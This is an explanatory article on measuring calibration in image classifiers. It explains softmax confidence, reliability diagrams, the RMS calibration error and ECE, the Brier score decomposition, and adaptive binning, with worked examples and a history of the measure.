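# Calibration error for image classifiers: the RMS measure, adaptive binning and the use of confidence in safety decisions

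## What a classifier's confidence means and when it is calibrated

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image a label, such as "dog" or "truck", from a fixed list of classes. It also gives a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people usually read as the probability that the label is right. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right at every level, so that, for example, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Most classifiers are miscalibrated to some degree, and the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error expresses how much as a single number. This error matters because people use the confidence to make decisions. When it is low, a car can rely on its other sensors, or a hospital can call in a doctor.

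### From an image to a confidence

Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers that are set by training on examples. The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, with three per pixel for the strengths of red, green and blue. Each layer combines the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. A logit can be any positive or negative number and has no unit. A higher logit for "dog" than for "cat" means only that the network's arithmetic favours "dog".

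The number of logits depends on the data. Three collections of labelled photographs turn up again and again in calibration research, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used all of them:

- CIFAR-10 has small colour images, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes, with 10,000 images for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has images of the same size and a test set of the same size, but 100 classes.
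- ImageNet, in its 2012 version, has photographs of natural scenes in 1,000 classes, about 1.3 million of them for training.

A function called the softmax turns the logits into something that looks like a set of probabilities. If there are K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the softmax output for class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The classifier labels an image with the class that has the largest output, and that output is its confidence. Suppose a classifier has three classes, dog, cat and horse, and its logits for a photograph are 3.0, 1.2 and 0.5. Their exponentials are roughly 20.1, 3.3 and 1.6, which add up to about 25. Dividing each by the total gives 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07, so the label is "dog" and the confidence is 80%.

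The exponential in the softmax makes every output positive, and the division makes the outputs sum to one, whatever the scores are. The calculation does not take into account how often the classifier is right. John Bridle, who brought the softmax into neural networks in 1989, used it because he wanted outputs with "the simple mathematical properties of conditional probability distributions" over the class labels.

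It is easy to see how little the form settles. Halve the three logits above and the softmax gives "dog" a confidence of 59%. Double them and it gives 97%. "Dog" comes first every time, so if someone halved or doubled the logits for every image, the classifier would make exactly the same mistakes on exactly the same images. It would have one accuracy and three different average confidences, and at most one of the three versions could be calibrated. (The same fact makes a cheap repair possible, since dividing all the logits by a well-chosen number changes the confidences and leaves the labels alone.)

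There is a reasonable argument that training makes a network's confidence calibrated. Networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Averaged over an unlimited supply of images, this loss reaches its minimum only when the outputs equal the true class probabilities. Richard and Lippmann (1991) ran simulations in which network outputs estimated those probabilities well, but they noted that the accuracy of the estimates depends on the complexity of the network, the amount of training data, and how closely that data reflects the real distribution of cases.

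Real training does not meet these conditions. It goes over a finite set of images many times and treats each image's single label as 100% certain. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further by raising its confidence. That high confidence is harmless on the training images, where the network's predictions are nearly all correct, but it stays high on new images, where the network makes more mistakes.

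A number between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) uses "probability" only for numbers that represent the chance that a prediction is correct. To find out whether a classifier's confidences qualify, people have to compare them with how often its past predictions were correct.

### What calibration requires

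The standard analogy for such a record is weather forecasting. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain and the next day is dry, the forecast was not wrong, since it left a 30% chance of a dry day. But of all the days for which the forecaster announced 70%, about 70% should have been wet. If only half were, the forecaster's "70%" really means 50%, and anyone who plans around it should know that. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes at length a passage in which the UK Met Office used to explain its forecasts to the public in a similar way, asking readers to look at "a long run of days".

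If a calibrated classifier labels 100 photographs "dog", each at 80% confidence, about 80 of them will show dogs. In a sample this small, chance alone will routinely move the count by four or so in either direction. A count of 60 would be too low to be plausibly due to chance and would suggest that the classifier is overconfident.

The formal definition puts this in one line:

$$P(\text{label correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

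The left side is the probability that the label is right, given that the confidence has the value c. This probability is taken over the population of images and true labels from which the classifier's inputs come, so a classifier is calibrated only with respect to a particular population. "For every c" means that the two sides must match at each confidence level, whether 60%, 80% or 99%, so underconfidence at one level cannot offset overconfidence at another. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) applies the condition only to values that the forecaster actually uses. A softmax classifier's confidence is the largest of K numbers that sum to one, so it cannot be below 1/K, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

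Calibration can be judged only over a group of predictions, not from a single image. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of a prediction with confidence 0.7. The confidence is off by 0.3 if the prediction is right (outcome 1) and by 0.7 if it is wrong (outcome 0). Only a confidence of exactly 0 or 1 can match a single outcome. But if seven of ten predictions at 0.7 are right, their confidence matches their accuracy exactly.

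Dawid pointed out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that judging a forecaster by calibration does not require knowing the "true" probability of rain on a particular day, a quantity that is hard even to define. The same holds for image classifiers. A photograph can clearly show a dog and still receive 80% confidence, because the 80% describes how often the classifier should be right across all the images that receive that confidence.

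Softmax confidences are continuous, so a value such as 0.8017 may occur only once in a test set, and no finite test set can be used to estimate the left side of the definition at every exact value. In practice, researchers group nearby confidences into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy.

The definition also pools all the labels together and considers only the top one. Suppose that half of the predictions made at 80% confidence are "dog" and right 90% of the time, while the other half are "cat" and right 70% of the time. The classifier passes because the overall rate is 80%. It would fail a stricter definition, class-wise calibration, which requires the probabilities for each class to match frequencies separately. Full multiclass calibration, also stricter, requires the entire list of probabilities to be correct, so that images with outputs of 70%, 10% and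 20% belong to the three classes in those proportions. Silva Filho and colleagues complain that later authors do not always appreciate how much weaker the top-label version is. It is also the most common version, according to Lane, and the only one available when a system reports only its first choice. The stricter versions matter most when missing an unlikely class would be disastrous. For example, a 5% chance of a pedestrian deserves attention even if the top label is "shadow".

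### Reading a reliability diagram

The usual way to show calibration is a reliability diagram. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots one point (or bar) per bin, with the bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy, the share of correct labels, on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points follow the diagonal from bottom left to top right.

A point below the diagonal means that accuracy is lower than confidence, so the classifier is overconfident at that level. A point above it means the classifier is underconfident. The same classifier can be underconfident around 50% confidence and overconfident around 90%. Valdenegro-Toro considers overconfidence worse because it produces a false sense of security. That seems right for most safety uses, though underconfidence is also a problem if it sends half of all cases to a doctor.

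Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reading the reliability diagram horizontally, so that an overconfident point is too far to the right. People tend to read it vertically and see the point as too low, but the accuracy in a bin is an observed fact, while the confidence can be adjusted.

Two old tables of rain forecasts make good practice. In the first, published in 1920, the American meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck grouped the results of 123 forecasts in steps of ten percentage points. After the 31 forecasts of 20 to 29%, it rained 7 times, or 23%, which is almost on the diagonal. After the 15 forecasts of 40 to 49%, it rained 8 times, or 53%, so that point is above the diagonal and the forecasts look too low. But 15 forecasts are very few. If the true rate had been 45%, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of rain after 8 or more of them.

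*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) sorted 85 forecasts into five groups by their stated probability of rain. It rained in 50% of cases when that probability was 80 to 100%, and in 40% when it was 60 to 79%. Both points fall far below the diagonal of a reliability diagram because it rained much less often than forecast. The forecasts still carried information, since rain was more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

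A reliability diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds. A large gap at 30% confidence may come from a handful of images, while nearly all the others have confidence near 99%. For this reason Guo and colleagues print a histogram of the confidences above the diagram. Without one, a reader has reason to be a little suspicious of the diagram's most striking points.

### Accuracy is a separate matter

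A more accurate classifier can be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-100 by comparing LeNet, a five-layer network of a 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2015. The ResNet labelled more images correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and the two differed by 16.5 percentage points on average across its bins. For LeNet the average difference was 4.9 points, and its accuracy roughly matched its confidence across the bins. The ResNet was the better choice for getting the most correct labels, but someone deciding which labels to distrust could not take its confidences at face value.

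A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated but inaccurate. Take a program that ignores the image, picks one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes at random and always reports a confidence of 10%. It is right one time in ten, exactly as often as its confidence indicates. A weather forecaster can do the same by looking up how often it rains in an average year and announcing that percentage every morning. Dawid mentions such a forecaster as proof that calibration alone does not make forecasts good, and DeGroot and Fienberg call him "clearly useless". He cannot tell wet days from dry ones, an ability that DeGroot and Fienberg formalized and called refinement.

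### From rain to photographs

Brier's 1950 paper is best known for the Brier score, which compares stated probabilities with what happened. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had an incentive to game the verification system. He warned that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself", and he wanted a score that rewarded honest probabilities.

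The US National Weather Service has issued rain probabilities to the public since 1965, according to *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*, which reports two experiments with its staff. This gave forecasters practice and may have made them better. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported evidence from such programmes that weather forecasters could state probabilities reliably. Forecasters have an advantage over many experts because they make the same kind of prediction every day and learn the answer the next. Statisticians then took up the subject. Dawid wrote about what a rational forecaster should believe about his own calibration, and DeGroot and Fienberg showed how to split a score such as Brier's into calibration and refinement parts. They were already thinking of doctors and economists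 as well as meteorologists.

Machine learning researchers took up calibration late. In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana reported that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks, which made the problem look small. It seemed more serious after Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern networks were more accurate but no longer calibrated. Lane counts roughly ten new calibration metrics a year since then, and 82 major ones in all.

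The RMS calibration error slightly predates this rush. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015) defined it in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* for software that analyses text, to check whether a program's probabilities were good enough to pass on to the next stage of an analysis. It is the square root of the calibration part of the Brier score, which DeGroot and Fienberg had separated out.

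## The RMS calibration error and its relation to the Brier score

A reliability diagram shows the calibration gap at each confidence level. The RMS calibration error combines these gaps into one number. For example, suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and uses only three confidence levels, so binning is unnecessary.

| Confidence | Images | Correct labels | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
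| 0.99 | 600 | 582 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 35 | 0.35 | −0.20 |

The gap is accuracy minus confidence, so a negative gap means overconfidence. This classifier is overconfident at all three confidence levels, and most of all at the lowest.

### From the gaps to one number

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the gap at each level: −0.02, −0.10 and −0.20.
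2. Square it: 0.0004, 0.01 and 0.04.
3. Average the squares, weighting each level by its share of the images: 0.6 × 0.0004 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.00724.
4. Take the square root, which is 0.085.

The root brings the result back to the scale of the confidences, so the RMS calibration error here is 8.5 percentage points. In general,

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(P(\text{label correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) - c\right)^2\right]}$$

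The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the classifier's confidence levels, with each level weighted by how often it occurs. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, a paper on improving probability forecasts, note that this is the same as giving every prediction equal weight. A confidence level that the classifier never uses has no effect on the result.

Nguyen and O'Connor wrote their definition for any yes-or-no event. An image classifier chooses among many classes, but its confidence applies to one such event, that its chosen label is correct. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) describe this conversion from many classes to a yes-or-no event in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) give the formula above in *AUGMIX* and call it "idealized" because it requires the true accuracy at every confidence level.

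The RMS calibration error and its square go by several names. Kumar and colleagues call the RMS version the calibration error. Foster and Hart omit the square root and call the result the calibration score. Meteorologists call the squared version "reliability", which is confusing because a perfectly reliable forecaster has a reliability of zero.

### The average gap and the largest gap

The expected calibration error (ECE) uses the size of each gap instead of its square:

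$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|P(\text{label correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) - c\right|\,\right]$$

In the example this is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.062. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap at any level, regardless of how many images are there:

$$\text{Maximum calibration error} = \max_c \left|P(\text{label correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) - c\right|$$

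Here it is 0.20, from the 100 images at confidence 0.55.

*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) defines a general calibration error that includes all three measures. It raises the gaps to a power q, averages them and takes the q-th root. Setting q = 1 gives the ECE, and q = 2 gives the RMS error. As q grows, the largest gap has more influence, and in the limit the error equals that gap.

The RMS error can never be smaller than the ECE. The variance of any set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, and a variance cannot be negative. Apply that to the sizes of the gaps, and it follows that

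$$(\text{RMS calibration error})^2 = \text{ECE}^2 + \text{variance of the gap sizes}$$

In the example, 0.00724 = 0.00384 + 0.00340. The two measures are equal only when the gap has the same size at every level the classifier uses. Neither can exceed the largest gap, since each is a kind of average of the gaps.

Foster and Hart also give a bound in the other direction. The squared RMS error is at most the ECE, because no gap is larger than 1. So if one measure shrinks to zero, the other does too. But the bound is loose, since an ECE of 0.01 allows an RMS error anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10.

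Squaring makes a gap that is twice as large count four times as much. The effect on the example is considerable:

| Confidence | Share of images | Share of ECE | Share of squared RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60% | 19% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 30% | 48% | 41% |
| 0.55 | 10% | 32% | 55% |

A tenth of the images produces more than half of the squared error, while the 600 images at 0.99 confidence contribute little to it. Because squaring gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, the RMS error and the ECE can rank two classifiers differently. A classifier whose accuracy is 7 points below its confidence at every level has a worse ECE than the one in the example (0.070 against 0.062) but a better RMS error (0.070 against 0.085).

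I'd-rather-count readers may prefer the ECE, which has a very direct meaning.

 

The confidences in the example imply 6 + 60 + 45 = 111 wrong labels, but the classifier makes 18 + 90 + 65 = 173 mistakes. The 62 unexpected mistakes, divided by 1,000 images, give the ECE of 0.062. This works only because all the gaps have the same sign. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* similarly calls the absolute version the most interpretable because it limits the average error in an expected cost computed from the confidences. An RMS error of 0.085 does not correspond to a count of unexpected mistakes.

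Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters most, but a single rare confidence level can determine it. The ECE and RMS error are averages, so they can hide a large error that affects few images. If a classifier is calibrated on 99% of images and overconfident by 50 points on the remaining 1%, its ECE is 0.005, its RMS error is 0.05 and its maximum is 0.50. The RMS error is more sensitive to the overconfidence than the ECE, but most people would still consider 0.05 a decent result.

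### How the Brier score splits in two

The best argument for squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy comes from the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. For a classifier's confidence, the outcome is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct label at confidence 0.80 therefore scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and a wrong one scores 0.8² = 0.64.

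Write p_c for the accuracy at confidence c. A share p_c of the labels at that level is correct and scores (1 − c)², while the rest score c². The average score at that level is

$$p_c(1-c)^2 + (1-p_c)c^2 = c^2 - 2cp_c + p_c$$

Adding and subtracting p_c² turns the right side into

$$(p_c - c)^2 + p_c(1-p_c)$$

The first term is the squared calibration gap. Averaging over all levels gives

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(p_c - c)^2\right]}_{\text{squared RMS calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p_c(1-p_c)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

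*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out this algebra for a finite number of levels. Foster and Hart derive the same result more quickly from the rule that the average square of a quantity equals its variance plus the square of its mean. According to Silva Filho and colleagues, the meteorologist Frederick Sanders split the Brier score into two such parts in 1963, and DeGroot and Fienberg later extended the split to a class of scores.

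For the example, the parts are:

| Confidence | Squared gap | p_c(1 − p_c) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0004 | 0.0291 | 0.0295 |
| 0.80 | 0.0100 | 0.2100 | 0.2200 |
| 0.55 | 0.0400 | 0.2275 | 0.2675 |
| Weighted average | 0.00724 | 0.10321 | 0.11045 |

Scoring the 1,000 predictions individually gives the same total. The squared errors for the 827 correct predictions and 173 wrong ones add up to 110.45, an average of 0.110 per image.

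Refinement depends only on how the classifier sorts the images into levels, not on the confidence attached to each level. It is zero when the labels at each level are all correct or all wrong, and its maximum is 0.25, when half the labels at every level are correct. For example, a forecaster who announces a 75% chance of rain before every wet day and a 25% chance before every dry one has a refinement of zero and an RMS calibration error of 0.25.

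Meteorologists often split refinement further, into uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is what the refinement would be if the classifier gave every image the same confidence, which in the example is 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Resolution is how much the classifier reduces this by separating images it labels well from images it labels badly. Here it is 0.040, which leaves a refinement of 0.103.

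The split also works on the numbers in Brier's original paper. In his table of ten forecasts, it rained on three days. He calculated that forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day would have scored 0.42, and forecasting 20% every day would have scored 0.44. Brier added up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", which gives twice the score used today for yes-or-no events, so the modern values are 0.21 and 0.22. Both sets of forecasts have a refinement of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The extra 0.01 in the second score is the square of its calibration gap, 0.10.

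Work on classification often still follows that older convention and uses "Brier score" to mean the sum over all the classes. If the photograph with softmax outputs of 0.80 for dog, 0.13 for cat and 0.07 for horse does show a dog, it scores 0.04 on the dog label alone and about 0.06 over the three classes. The squared RMS calibration error is part of the label-only score.

### What the Brier score hides

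In the example, refinement makes up 93% of the Brier score and miscalibration 7%, so a low Brier score is poor evidence of good calibration. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) makes this point to medical researchers, using simulated patients whose true risks were known. A model that gave each patient's true probability of smoking had a median Brier score of 0.168, while a model that overstated nearly every risk of osteoporosis by ten percentage points scored 0.064. The osteoporosis model scored better because osteoporosis is rare and most people's risk is close to zero.

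Another of Hoessly's simulations used risks spread evenly between 0 and 1. With perfect predictions, the median Brier score was 0.166. It rose to 0.176 when he added 0.1 to every prediction, and also when he added or subtracted 0.1 at random. The constant shift makes predictions 0.1 too high at almost every level, so the extra 0.01 is miscalibration. The random shifts mostly cancel within each level, and most of the increase is in the refinement term. Assessing calibration therefore requires looking at the calibration term separately.

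### Why forecasters square the gap

A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is proper, but the average absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not. Suppose labels are correct 70% of the time. The expected absolute difference is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.70 and only 0.30 at a confidence of 1.00, so exaggerating confidence improves the score. With squared differences, the expected values are 0.21 and 0.30, so the accurate confidence of 0.70 scores better.

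The ECE is still valid, since it compares confidence with accuracy rather than with single outcomes and is zero for a calibrated classifier. But Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that no fixed proper score has the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy as its calibration part, which is what remains after subtracting refinement. They recover the absolute gap only by letting the scoring formula change with each prediction.

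The squared gap also measures how much recalibration can improve the Brier score. Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the calibration term equals the drop in the score when each forecast is replaced by the observed frequency of the event when that forecast was given.

In the example, this changes 0.99 to 0.97, 0.80 to 0.70 and 0.55 to 0.35. The Brier score falls by 0.00724, from 0.11045 to 0.10321.

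Foster and Hart point out that this correction uses frequencies that nobody knows until the test is over. They prove that a forecaster can still get the same improvement in the long run by replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecast was the same.

The squared gap between confidence and accuracy also roughly tracks the harm that overconfidence does to decisions. Suppose people accept a label if its confidence is above some threshold and check it otherwise. At confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.70, overconfidence changes the decision only if the threshold lies between those two numbers. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that happens one time in ten, and when it does, accuracy falls short of the threshold by 0.05 on average. The probability of a changed decision and the average shortfall are both proportional to the gap, so the expected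 harm is proportional to its square.

However, safety thresholds tend to be near the top of the confidence scale, where squaring helps least. A two-point gap counts the same at 0.99 as at 0.60, but at 0.99 it means the classifier makes three times as many mistakes as its confidence implies (18 instead of 6 in the example). Hoessly discusses a related case, an event with a 10% chance of happening. A forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 25% (0.1 against 0.1125), though many people would prefer the warning that the 25% forecast gives.

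The cross-entropy loss splits into calibration and refinement as well. Its calibration term at each level is

$$p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{c} + (1-p_c)\ln\frac{1-p_c}{1-c}$$

With this measure, the three levels in the example each contribute about a third, so the images at 0.99 are no longer negligible. However, the term becomes infinite if the classifier makes even one mistake at a confidence of exactly 1. Nguyen and O'Connor chose the squared version for this reason, since a measured accuracy near 0 or 1 is uncertain. Their choice is sensible for a general-purpose measure, but it makes the RMS error rather insensitive to mistakes at very high confidence.

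### The missing sign

The ECE, the RMS error and the maximum error do not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because each uses the square or absolute value of the difference between confidence and accuracy. If the accuracy at confidence 0.80 had been 0.90 instead of 0.70, the classifier would be underconfident on those 300 images, but all three measures would stay the same.

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023)

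*Beyond Deep Ensembles*, a large comparison of methods for estimating a network's uncertainty, proposes a signed version of the ECE that keeps the direction of the error. It averages the gaps with their signs, which gives overall accuracy minus average confidence. For the original example it is −0.062, and the minus sign correctly indicates overconfidence. In the altered example it is −0.002, because the overconfidence at two levels almost exactly offsets the underconfidence at the third. Because gaps can cancel in this way, the paper always reports the signed number next to the unsigned one.

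Berta and colleagues avoid the cancellation by splitting the ECE into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. In the altered example, the two parts are 0.032 and 0.030, which add up to the same 0.062 as before.

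## How adaptive binning estimates the error

The formulas for the RMS error and the ECE both require the true accuracy at every confidence level, but softmax confidences rarely repeat exactly. With only one prediction at each level, every squared gap in the RMS formula is the squared error of that prediction, so the result is the square root of the Brier score, which includes refinement as well as calibration error.

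Bins avoid this, but each bin must hold enough predictions to give a reliable estimate of their accuracy, and it must be narrow enough that the accuracy changes little inside it. Nguyen and O'Connor proposed adaptive binning, which fixes the number of predictions in each bin and sets the bin's width accordingly.

### The algorithm

The method has one setting, the target bin size β, and five steps:

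1. Sort the predictions from the lowest confidence to the highest.
2. Cut the sorted list into groups of β predictions.
3. If the last group has fewer than β, merge it with the one before.
4. In each bin, work out the accuracy and the mean confidence.
5. Square the difference between the two, weight it by the bin's share of all predictions, add up the results and take the square root.

For N predictions in T bins, where bin i holds nᵢ predictions with accuracy aᵢ and mean confidence cᵢ, this is

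$$\text{estimated RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{n_i}{N}\,(a_i - c_i)^2}$$

The third step can give the last bin, which holds the most confident predictions, almost twice as many predictions as each of the others. The fourth step uses the mean of the confidences in the bin, which can be far from the midpoint of the bin's range.

### Twelve predictions by hand

Suppose a classifier labels twelve images and β is four. The sorted predictions fall into three bins:

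| Confidences | Label correct? | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42, 0.55, 0.63, 0.72 | no, yes, no, yes | 0.580 | 0.50 | −0.080 |
| 0.81, 0.88, 0.93, 0.96 | yes, no, yes, yes | 0.895 | 0.75 | −0.145 |
| 0.98, 0.99, 0.995, 0.999 | yes, yes, yes, yes | 0.991 | 1.00 | +0.009 |

The squared gaps are 0.0064, 0.0210 and 0.0001. The bins are the same size, so the weighted average is the plain average, 0.0092, and its square root is 0.096.

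Equal-width bins of 0.2 group the same predictions differently:

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.485 | 0.50 | +0.015 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 | 0.675 | 0.50 | −0.175 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 8 | 0.943 | 0.875 | −0.068 |

Weighting the squared gaps by 2, 2 and 8 gives an RMS error of 0.091. The two estimates are close, but the gaps in the bins differ. With equal-width bins, the largest gap comes from only two images, one labelled correctly and one incorrectly. The top equal-width bin also combines the mistake at 0.88 confidence with four nearly certain labels, while adaptive binning puts them in separate bins.

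Setting β to five cuts the images into groups of five, five and two. The merging rule then combines the last two groups into one of seven, and the estimate falls to 0.082. All three calculations use the same classifier and images, so the estimates differ only because the bins do.

### Why equal-width bins do badly

How far can chance move the accuracy in a bin? If the bin holds β predictions and the true accuracy is p, the standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) is

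$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}} \le \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{\beta}}$$

The bound holds because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. For bins of 100 the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, and for bins of 1,000 at most 1.6. At an accuracy of 99%, a bin of 100 has a standard error of only 1 point. Adaptive binning gives every bin the same maximum standard error, which the person running the test sets by choosing β.

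With equal-width bins, some bins may hold too few images to measure accuracy reliably, because neural networks tend to give most images a confidence close to 1. For example, with 10,000 test images and 15 bins, the top bin might hold 9,000 images and a lower one only 20. The measured accuracy in the small bin could easily be off by 10 points. Chance hardly affects the top bin, but it covers confidences from 0.933 to 1, so it combines labels that should be wrong one time in fifteen with labels that should almost never be wrong. Adaptive binning with 100 images per bin would split those 9,000 images into 90 groups.

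Nguyen and O'Connor encountered the problem in text, where a program decides for each word whether it is, say, a noun, and most of its probabilities are near 0 or 1. They plotted the same predictions with equal-width bins of 0.02 and 0.1, and then with adaptive bins of 1,000 predictions each. Only the equal-width plots had wide error bars in the middle of the scale. Reliability diagrams also usually fail to show how many predictions each point represents. The adaptive diagram partly fixes this, because its points are closer together where there are more predictions.

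*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) reports that one or two of the equal-width bins typically contribute most of the ECE on image classifiers. It also gives an example in which averaging within a bin cancels nearly all the error. A classifier makes 450 predictions at 52% confidence, all wrong, and 550 at 58%, all right. Both groups fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the mean confidence is 55.3% and the accuracy is 55%, so the estimated error is 0.003. The true RMS error is 0.47. Adaptive bins of 100 predictions each give 0.44, because only one of the ten bins mixes the two groups.

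Adaptive bins also have a drawback, which Nixon and colleagues acknowledge. Where predictions are sparse, a bin must cover a wide range of confidence to include enough of them. In the twelve-prediction example, the lowest bin spans 30 percentage points and the highest only 2. Accuracy averaged over a 30-point range may not describe any of the images in the bin very well.

### A confidence interval by simulation

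A different sample of test images would have given a different estimate, and Nguyen and O'Connor simulate this variation. For each bin of nᵢ images, they draw a new accuracy from a normal distribution centred on the measured accuracy aᵢ, with variance aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)/nᵢ, and set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. They then recompute the RMS error from the drawn accuracies and the original mean confidences. They repeat the draw and the calculation 10,000 times. The 95% interval is the average of the simulated errors plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation.

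The normal distribution is a fair approximation in large bins, and their bins held at least 200 predictions, with a target of 5,000 in the main experiments. In one of these experiments, two simple programs judged whether tweets were "happy", with RMS errors of 0.105 and 0.041. With 5,000 tweets per bin, the standard error of each bin's accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two programs.

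The simulation is less reliable for small bins. In the twelve-prediction example, all four predictions in the top bin are correct, so the bin's variance is zero and every simulated accuracy is exactly 1. But a classifier that is right 80% of the time would also get four out of four in about 41% of such samples. The simulation gives no uncertainty for any bin without mistakes, and image classifiers produce many such bins.

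The interval is also centred too high. The measured accuracies already contain noise, and the simulation adds more, which on average widens the gaps between confidence and accuracy. For the twelve predictions, the simulated errors average roughly 0.18, nearly twice the estimate of 0.096, and the interval runs from about 0 to 0.36. Both problems nearly disappear in bins of 5,000, but they may not in the bins of 100 that became standard for images.

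### From text to images

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich brought the measure to image classifiers in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). Outlier exposure trains a classifier on extra images from outside its classes so that it learns to be unsure about them. To estimate the RMS error, the paper uses bins of about 100 predictions each instead of equally spaced bins, because the confidences are not spread evenly.

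Their test was harsher than the usual one. Half of the images came from the kind of data the classifier was trained on and half from other sources, and any label the classifier gave to an image from the other sources counted as wrong. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with recalibrated confidences had an RMS error of 19.4%, which outlier exposure reduced to 9.3%. The average absolute gap, computed from the same bins, fell from 12.6% to 5.6%. These figures are not comparable with results on ordinary test sets, even though the measure has the same name.

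Hendrycks, Kimin Lee and Mazeika used the measure again in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). Pre-training means training a network on a large collection of images before training it on the task at hand. A network trained on CIFAR-10 alone had an RMS error of 6.4%, compared with 2.9% for one pre-trained on ImageNet. The error at least halved on every dataset they tried.

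Later in 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced AugMix, a method that trains classifiers on mixtures of distorted images. They put 100 predictions in each bin, which gives 100 bins for a CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, and contrasted this with the 15 equal-width bins of Guo and colleagues. They reported that AugMix lowered the RMS error on both clean and distorted images.

PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, part of a library for detecting unfamiliar inputs, contains a function attributed to one of Hendrycks's code repositories. Its default bin size is 100, and it merges leftover predictions into the last bin, as the algorithm requires. But the loop that adds up the squared gaps stops one bin early, so it leaves out the most confident predictions. The function still divides by the total number of predictions, which in effect treats the missing bin as perfectly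 calibrated.

On 10,000 images this affects 1% of the predictions and rarely matters much. On a test set of 250 images, the function skips the 150 with the highest confidence, which in a medical setting are the predictions a doctor would be least inclined to check. With 100 to 199 images there is only one bin, so the function returns an error of zero for any classifier. Someone with a small medical dataset could mistake that zero for excellent calibration.

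The measure has since been used for language models again. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for a test of 2,500 very hard questions, reports an RMS calibration error computed with the default settings of a 2022 implementation by Hendrycks and co-authors. The confidence is a number that the language model writes next to its answer. These numbers are often round, so many can be tied, and adaptive binning has no rule for ties. If 600 answers all have a confidence of 90%, bins of 100 will split them according to whatever order the sorting leaves them in. This was not much of a concern for image classifiers, because softmax confidences rarely tie.

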